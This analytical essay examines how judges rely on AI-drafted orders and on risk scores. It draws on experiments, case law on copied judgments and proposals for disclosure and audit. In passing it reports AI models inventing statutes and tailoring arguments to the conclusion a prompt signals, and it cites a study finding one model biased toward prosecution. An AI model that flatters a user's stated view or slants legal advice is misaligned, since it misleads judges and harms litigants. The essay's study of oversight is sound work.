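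Law students also work faster with AI. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which upper-level students did tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints. They used either a model that searches outside sources or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and their productivity rose by about 30% to over 100%. Neither the students nor the Pakistani judges received drafts with deliberate mistakes, so nobody measured how many they would have missed.

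### Whether AI reasoning looks wrong to a reader

Recent tests suggest that an instinct for when something in a draft sounds wrong won't be much help to a reviewer who doesn't plan to check every step.

In Poland, researchers had AI models take the exam for membership of the National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Part of the exam is writing a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 cited statutes that don't exist and applied real provisions to points they don't cover. The researchers observed, but did not measure, that the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, even to the human jury. The jury members knew they were grading the text, and a judge with a full docket will usually read less suspiciously. The models have improved since the study.

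Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have given AI models two cases that US federal judges had already decided in experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a war crimes appeal that 31 judges had decided. The original researchers had varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. Remorse was not supposed to affect the legal question.

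GPT-4o decided the case 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. It mostly followed the precedent, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The judges were influenced mostly by the defendant's character and little by the precedent. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. In that combination, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

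The short written reasons are more relevant to AI drafts than the verdicts are. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and the statute in 76%, compared with 34% for the judges. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decision, and GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's approach would "certainly not strike experienced lawyers as anomalous."

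The judges had only an hour, which probably explains some of the contradictions. The time limit doesn't explain why none of them mentioned sympathy, which apparently influenced them. Reasons written by a judge can also leave out what influenced the decision, so a reader can't identify an AI draft by looking for reasons that seem too purely legal.

In *Silicon Formalism*, 61 judges decided a more ordinary case. A passenger is severely injured in a car crash, and the judge has to choose between Kansas law, which limits her damages for pain and similar harm to $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would give her $750,000. Half of the judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place of the accident. The rest sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the closest connection to the case. In this experiment, that was supposedly the state where both people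 lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 of its runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's opinions and found them all clear, accurate and well written. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The 52% figure probably makes the judges look worse than they were. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, so some of the supposed errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. A judge who thinks it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds may interpret a flexible test in her favor.

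GPT-4.1, one of the older models, was right half the time overall. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived. An error like this could go undetected, because a judge in Wyoming who doubted the answer and asked the model to try again would have got the same wrong answer each time.

Both experiments show that a good model's reasoning can pass for a competent judge's. But neither gave a human judge an AI draft, so we don't know whether the judge who wants to give the woman her $750,000 would still sign a well-written order that gives her $250,000.

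### The missing experiment

The car crash case would be a good basis for an experiment comparing scores with drafts, because there is already a record of what 61 judges did without help. The Wyoming version is better than the South Dakota one because its rule leaves less room to argue about the right answer.

Researchers would randomly assign judges to four groups. The first would get no help. The second would get only a recommendation and a score, such as "Nebraska law, 8 out of 10." The third would also get three sentences of reasons, and the fourth would get the recommendation and score with a complete draft order, ready to sign. The recommendation has to be the same for all three groups that get help, because otherwise differences between them could come from the quality of the advice rather than its form.

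Each judge would decide several cases of this kind, and the tool would be wrong in perhaps one in five. If it were wrong more often, the judges would soon stop trusting it. The mistakes should vary. One draft could cite an invented case, another put the accident in the wrong state, and a third omit the decision that settles the issue. If *From Process to Evidence* is right, judges will find the omission hardest to catch.

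The main result would be the share of judges in each group who adopt the wrong answer, minus the share who reach it without help. In a hypothetical example, 20% of judges get a case wrong unaided, 30% with the score and 55% with the draft. The score would then have added 10 percentage points of error and the draft 35. Researchers would also have to count how often judges reject correct advice, because a group that distrusts all advice would look careful if researchers counted only the cases where the advice was wrong.

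The researchers could test whether a draft makes delegation harder to notice by showing the signed orders to experienced lawyers and asking which judges had simply accepted the tool's answer. They could also ask the judges a week later which reasons they had thought of themselves. Judges who had received a draft might well claim some of its reasons as their own, and if so, a court couldn't rely on them to report how much the software had contributed.

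Researchers could usefully split the draft group in two and have half of the judges write down a provisional result before they open the draft, along the lines of Quebec's checklist. If the provisional note halved the number of wrong orders, courts would have a simple remedy that doesn't depend on detecting AI.

In an experiment, the same judge should not get drafts in some cases and scores in others, because someone who has read ten AI drafts may begin to organize their own opinions the way the drafts do. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how differences in judges' responsiveness to a tool can bias an experiment's estimate of the tool's effect.

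Recruiting enough judges is the main practical obstacle. Suppose each judge sees one case with either a wrong score or a wrong draft. If 40% accept the wrong score and 60% accept the wrong draft, a trial needs roughly 100 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 50%, it needs nearly 400 in each group. Only 112 federal judges answered the 2025 survey, so American researchers would need a court system's help to recruit enough, which the JudgeGPT study had in Pakistan.

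The cases would have to be imaginary, since planting errors in real ones would be unethical. That probably makes the results too optimistic, because a judge who knows researchers are watching and has no other files waiting will check a draft more carefully than at the end of a long day in court. Giving each judge twenty files and one afternoon would bring the test closer to ordinary work.

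## Whether a reasoned draft hides delegated judgment better than a score

No experiment has directly compared reasoned drafts with scores, so the comparison has to rely on the record each one leaves and on how courts have treated decision-makers who signed text that others wrote for them. Those cases go back to the 1930s, and appeal courts have let most of the decisions stand.

### One bail decision made twice

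Police have charged a 24-year-old man with burglary. He has a job, rents a room and missed a court date two years ago. His sister tells the judge he can stay with her until the trial. The judge has to release him or keep him in jail.

In one version of the case, court staff give the judge a printout that scores the man's risk of missing court again at 7 out of 10. The judge keeps him in jail and writes two paragraphs of reasons, which mention the score and the missed date.

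In the other version, a clerk gives an AI tool the police report, both lawyers' filings and a note of what the sister said. The tool drafts a four-page detention order that discusses the missed date, the job, the sister's offer and several real cases. The judge reads it, changes one sentence and signs it.

| | Score of 7 out of 10 | Four-page AI draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stays in the file | The printout and the judge's two paragraphs | The signed order, usually without the draft or the prompt |
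| What the man can contest | The facts behind the score, the tool's accuracy, and the weight the judge gave it | Any fact, case or inference in the four pages |
| What an appeal court sees | A machine's number beside a judge's short reasons | Four pages that appear to be the judge's own |

The draft gives the man more to argue about than the score does. Suppose he missed the court date because he was in hospital. If the order states that he chose not to attend, his lawyer can produce the hospital record and challenge that sentence. If the judge relied on the score of 7 instead, the lawyer may get the missed date corrected but not learn how much the correction should lower the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the company that sold the tool treated its formula as a trade secret.

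But the man can't contest the software's part in the second version, because he has no reason to suspect that it had one.

### Why a draft would hide more

A judge who is given a score still has to write the reasons. Some judges may write the same two paragraphs for everyone who scores above 6, but a lawyer can at least ask why a score of 7 outweighs the sister's offer.

In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024), a law professor at the University of Virginia, separates the parts of a ruling that AI can help with: the result, the legal rule and the written opinion. A score guides the result and leaves the opinion to the judge. A judge who asks for a draft may think it helps only with the opinion. But Re points out that a judge could choose both the result and the rule independently, then change their mind about both while writing with AI. In the bail case, the judge may have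 leaned toward release before opening the four-page draft, and nobody else would know.

The score also stays on the printout whatever the judge decides. Researchers with a few thousand printouts can therefore count how often judges agreed with the score, as they did in Wisconsin and Utah. An AI draft becomes the decision itself, and once the judge signs it, the original usually disappears or sits in an account that outsiders can't open. This difference comes from record-keeping rather than from the form of the advice, since courts usually keep the printouts and not the drafts but could do the reverse.

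A judge who leaves the reasoning to AI may do better on appeal than one who works from a score and writes brief reasons. An appeal court that reads two thin paragraphs and a number may send the case back for a fuller explanation, but it will probably uphold four orderly pages that deal with every argument. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, relays a warning about American benefit appeals that a lazy reviewer could approve an AI ruling that a court then can't overturn. The concern is greatest for facts and credibility, where appeal courts usually defer to whoever heard the witnesses. If the four pages include a finding that a witness is unreliable, an appeal court will assume that the judge watched her and formed that view, even though the finding came from software that never saw her.

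The duty to give reasons also creates demand for AI drafts. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American law requires agencies to explain their reasoning cogently in writing, which can take a lot of time. A draft can reduce that work, but an official who uses a risk score still has to write the whole explanation.

Before any ruling, a judge makes dozens of small choices, such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve attention. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues in *Invisible Judgments* (2026) that today's tools hide these choices by compressing them into a polished answer, and considers this "far more dangerous than hallucinations" such as invented cases. A score compresses choices too, because somebody decided which facts earn points. But those choices are the same for every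 defendant, and outsiders can sometimes study them, whereas the choices in a draft can change with each case and each prompt.

### Why courts do not ask how a judge decided

The man's lawyer might want to ask the judge whether the four pages reflect the judge's own reasoning. American courts almost never allow that question, mainly because of the *Morgan* litigation over livestock-market fees in Kansas City, which reached the US Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941.

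Market agencies, the businesses that charged the fees, first complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had not personally considered the evidence, oral argument or briefs, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Morgan v. United States*. In 1936, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to determine whether the agencies had received a proper hearing.

Two years later the agencies won. The department had refused their request for a tentative report that they could respond to, according to PastPaperHero's *Morgan v. United States*, a summary for law students. The staff who had argued the government's case then prepared extensive findings, which the Secretary adopted with few changes. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the resulting order void because the agencies had not had the "full hearing" that the statute required.

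Apart from the technology, this was much like issuing a decision drafted by AI. Someone other than the decision-maker wrote the findings, and the losing side saw them too late to answer. The justices objected to the secrecy. They declined to consider how hard the Secretary had thought, holding that courts should not probe an official's mental processes.

The Secretary then reopened the case and used his 1933 findings as a starting point for a new order. The agencies challenged that order too, and a lower court let them question him at trial about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. His testimony showed that he had handled the enormous record much as a judge would, had met several times with the examiner who heard the evidence, and had disregarded a memo from an official who raised points in the agencies' favor. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v.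 Morgan* (1941) that he should never have faced these questions, adding that examining a judge in this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility."

The justices also disagreed about whether the Secretary had considered changes in the market, since the new order set the same rates as the 1933 order. Because the findings described the changes, the majority concluded that the Secretary had weighed them. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, noted that the examiner had kept almost every cost figure from 1933, down to the fourth decimal place, and thought the Secretary had plainly not considered the new conditions. Both sides could at least compare the final text with the one it started from, which only the judge's chambers could do in the bail case.

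The rule against questioning judges makes sense because nearly every losing party would like to cross-examine the judge, and few judges could accurately reconstruct why they decided a case a year ago. The Supreme Court later allowed agency officials to be questioned, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. An order that cites four people who may not exist might meet that standard, but an AI draft without such visible errors would not.

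### The replies in defense of drafts

People who are less worried about drafts can point to the hospital record, which the man's lawyer could use to prove a sentence in the draft false. Nobody can do that with a score of 7. If the drafts are accurate and the parties can test every claim in them, it may not matter much who wrote them.

Posner and Saran acknowledge in *Judge AI* that human judges' formal reasons also may not show how they reached a result. They doubt, too, that AI models explain their own decisions correctly. The reasons in a signed AI draft may therefore reflect neither the judge's thinking nor how the model reached its result. Posner and Saran suggest an arrangement in which AI decides openly and humans review the result, much as courts review agencies. This would delegate more than any judge in these cases did, but it would not hide the delegation, and the man in jail would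 at least know that he was appealing an AI's decision.

The most common reply is that clerks have always drafted decisions. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, a 2026 article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, argues that judges have reviewed, revised and signed other people's drafts for over a century without anyone calling it an abdication. If a clerk had written the same four pages, the man could not have questioned the clerk either, and the file would look the same.

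I don't think the clerk comparison settles the matter, because one model can draft for thousands of judges.

A clerk who is too harsh on people who miss court dates affects one courtroom for a year or two, but a model with the same tendency affects every court that uses it. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, cites a study of more than 140,000 legal memos in which ChatGPT systematically recommended prosecution, even when the researchers prompted it from the defense's side. Other models may not share that tendency, but a judge can't tell from a single four-page order whether the model that drafted it does.

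An AI draft can also show a judge that an opinion "won't write." If the judge asks the tool for an order releasing the man and the four pages it returns look weak, the judge may reconsider. Re expects this to happen sometimes but to become rarer overall. A likely cause is the tool's tendency to build an argument around a conclusion signaled in the prompt, which Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, describes in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*.

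Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a replication of a court argument in which a question to the model contained a made-up holding. The model reasoned from the holding as if it were real. If a judge types that the man "chose not to attend", the model will probably produce four pages that treat this as fact.

### Judgments copied from a party's lawyer

Appeal courts have had to decide whether a judge who copies one side's papers, sometimes almost word for word, has really judged the case.

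In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a North Carolina city that had given a man the job she applied for. The trial judge explained in a short memorandum why she had won, then asked her lawyer to draft full findings. After letting the city object to the draft, the judge issued findings that differed a good deal from it. The US Supreme Court criticized judges who adopt such drafts verbatim. But it held that even verbatim findings are the judge's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

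An English judge went much further in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), ruling for a trading firm that had sued a father and son over large debts on their accounts. He took almost all of his judgment from the closing submissions of the firm's lawyer, which he had received as an electronic file. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), he kept all the headings, and about 94% of the judgment was unaltered. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" and accepted that it gave the impression he had not considered both sides independently. It still dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation, because his reasons for deciding each issue were clear enough.

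The father and son had argued that the impression should count because nobody can know whether a judge thought independently (The Irish Times, *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*). They were right that nobody can know, and this applies even more to AI drafts. But if a bad impression had been enough, the firm would have had to pay for a second trial because of the judge's laziness.

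In the Canadian case, Eric Cojocaru suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured during labor. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. He had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written submissions without acknowledgment. British Columbia's appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

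The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013) disagreed. Courts presume that judges are honest and impartial, and copying rebuts that presumption only if a reasonable, well-informed observer would take it as a sign that the judge had not really considered the case or had not decided it independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments and changed the damages they asked for. Bennett Jones' *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (2013) cites the 47 paragraphs he wrote himself and his edits to the copied text.

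The justices then reviewed the findings themselves and rejected most of them. They cleared four of the five defendants, leaving only the doctor who had not properly explained the risk of a rupture. Any delay by the nurse, for example, could not have caused the injury, because nobody could have delivered the baby in time. Since 87% of the text was copied, these errors probably came from the family's lawyers. The judge had therefore passed the court's test for independent thought despite wrongly holding four of the five defendants liable.

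Appeal courts sometimes overturn copied judgments. In a 2012 case between the University of Alberta and a litigant named Chang, Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing after a judge issued copied reasons, according to ABlawg, a blog on Alberta law. Appeal courts look for signs that the judge dealt with the losing side's case. The share of copied text evidently doesn't decide the outcome, since the English judgment was upheld even though 94% of it was copied. According to New Law Journal's *Judgment* (2013), English judges may make extensive use of a lawyer's submissions, with acknowledgment, but must make clear that they considered the contrary arguments and used independent judgment.

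### When the copied author is a machine

A model has no client in the case, which removes one of the main objections to copied judgments. If the four pages had come from the prosecutor's office, the man could have complained that his opponent wrote the court's reasons. He can't make that complaint about a model's draft unless the clerk gave the model only the prosecutor's papers.

In other respects his position is worse. The father and son in England had read and answered the firm's submissions before the judge copied them. The market agencies in Kansas City won in 1938 because they had not had that chance. An AI draft is like a submission that neither side has seen. *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 paper on using AI to fill in missing contract terms, similarly argues that a judge who runs a contract through a model has in effect commissioned an expert report that no party can cross-examine.

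The losing side can't prove the copying afterwards. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the English appeal judges, observed that computers had made it very easy to do what the trial judge did and also very easy to demonstrate it. Copying an AI draft is just as easy, but it is no longer easy to demonstrate. Without the draft, nobody can work out that the bail order is 94% machine-written, and detection software gives at best a rough indication.

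The Canadian test is also hard to apply here. It depends on a reasonable person who knows the circumstances, and nobody outside chambers knows them. In Cojocaru, the justices could tell that the judge had departed from his source because they had the source. A model can easily produce the signs of independence that saved that judgment. A competent draft will reject one of the prosecutor's weaker arguments and accept one of the defense's, because the training text is full of judgments that do so.

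### What each proposal would reveal

Most proposals for making delegation visible involve telling the parties, keeping a record, or checking a sample of cases. They reveal quite different things.

The mildest form of disclosure is a line at the end of the order noting that AI helped prepare it. The man's lawyer would then read the four pages more suspiciously, but still couldn't tell whether the judge had decided first. Giving the lawyer the draft before the ruling would reveal far more. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this by proposing that judges tell the parties when an AI draft influenced a judgment and possibly give them the AI's report. The lawyer would need perhaps ten minutes to read the four pages and object that the man was in hospital. Comparing the draft with the signed order would show what the judge changed.

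*Generative Gap Filling* also proposes that judges disclose the model, version, prompt and settings in advance. The defense could then rerun the prompt. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran cite tests by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some models gave unstable answers to up to half of the questions when asked them repeatedly. Those models are now old. But if the tool recommended release in two runs out of five, an appeal court might be less persuaded by the confident prose of the version the judge signed.

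Retained logs would show the order of events. A prompt that reads "draft an order detaining him, because he has missed court before and I don't believe the sister" is good evidence that the judge had already decided, while "Should I release him?" is evidence that the judge had not. If the time stamps show that the judge signed 90 seconds after the draft arrived, the judge didn't check it against the file, but a two-hour gap wouldn't prove that the judge did.

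The dispute is over who may read the logs. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* would make them a discoverable record, open to opposing parties and appeal courts. Dominguez Braswell thinks that records of a judge's developing views deserve at least as much protection as notes and draft opinions. American courts would probably side with her, given the *Morgan* cases. A sensible compromise would be to keep the logs sealed and let a different judge inspect them if a party finds a concrete problem, such as an invented fact. That would have quickly settled what happened in the South African school dispute, but it would not help a litigant whose case was decided with an AI draft that has no visible mistakes.

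Recording a provisional view takes the least work. Before opening any draft, the judge writes two lines, such as "Release to sister. One missed date, two years old." If the signed order then sends the man to jail, the record shows that the judge changed their mind after reading the draft. That change may have been right, but the judge should explain it. The note needs a reason as well as a result, because otherwise a judge could type "detain" every time.

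Several judges and scholars have made similar proposals, in which judges consider the case themselves before relying on AI. Schlegel's process in *AI in Chambers* (2025) starts with human review and direction without AI, followed by a neutral memo without conclusions. Re suggests barring judges from strong writing tools until they have grappled with the parties' opposing arguments. Dominguez Braswell would have the software store the judge's first leaning and show it again at the end, but warns that a badly designed prompt could harden a first instinct instead of testing it.

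Re also imagines a rule requiring an AI tool to write a dissent to every opinion. For the man charged with burglary, the judge would have to read four pages arguing for release before signing the four pages arguing for jail. If both versions are equally convincing, the quality of the one for jail is no evidence that he belongs there. The dissent would show how much discretion the judge had, but not whether the judge or the tool made the choice. Re concedes that readers might be persuaded by whichever version they read first or last.

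Random audits would reveal patterns that no single file can show. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* calls for independent bodies to check AI decisions periodically, and *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) argues that American law already requires agencies to evaluate such systems. Audits work much better if the court has kept provisional notes. For example, two courts might each issue 200 bail orders, with the final result matching the AI draft 194 times (97%) in each court.

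| Hypothetical audit of 200 orders | Court A | Court B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft matched the judge's first view, and the judge signed it | 160 | 190 |
| Draft differed, and the judge followed the draft | 34 | 4 |
| Draft differed, and the judge kept the first view | 6 | 6 |

The judges in Court A gave up their first view in 34 of 40 disagreements, while those in Court B did so in 4 of 10, but the two courts look identical without the notes. Some of the 34 changes may have been improvements, so the auditors would still have to read those files. The man in jail would probably learn the results too late for his own case, but the next defendant's lawyer could cite them when asking the judge to state a view before anyone opens the draft.
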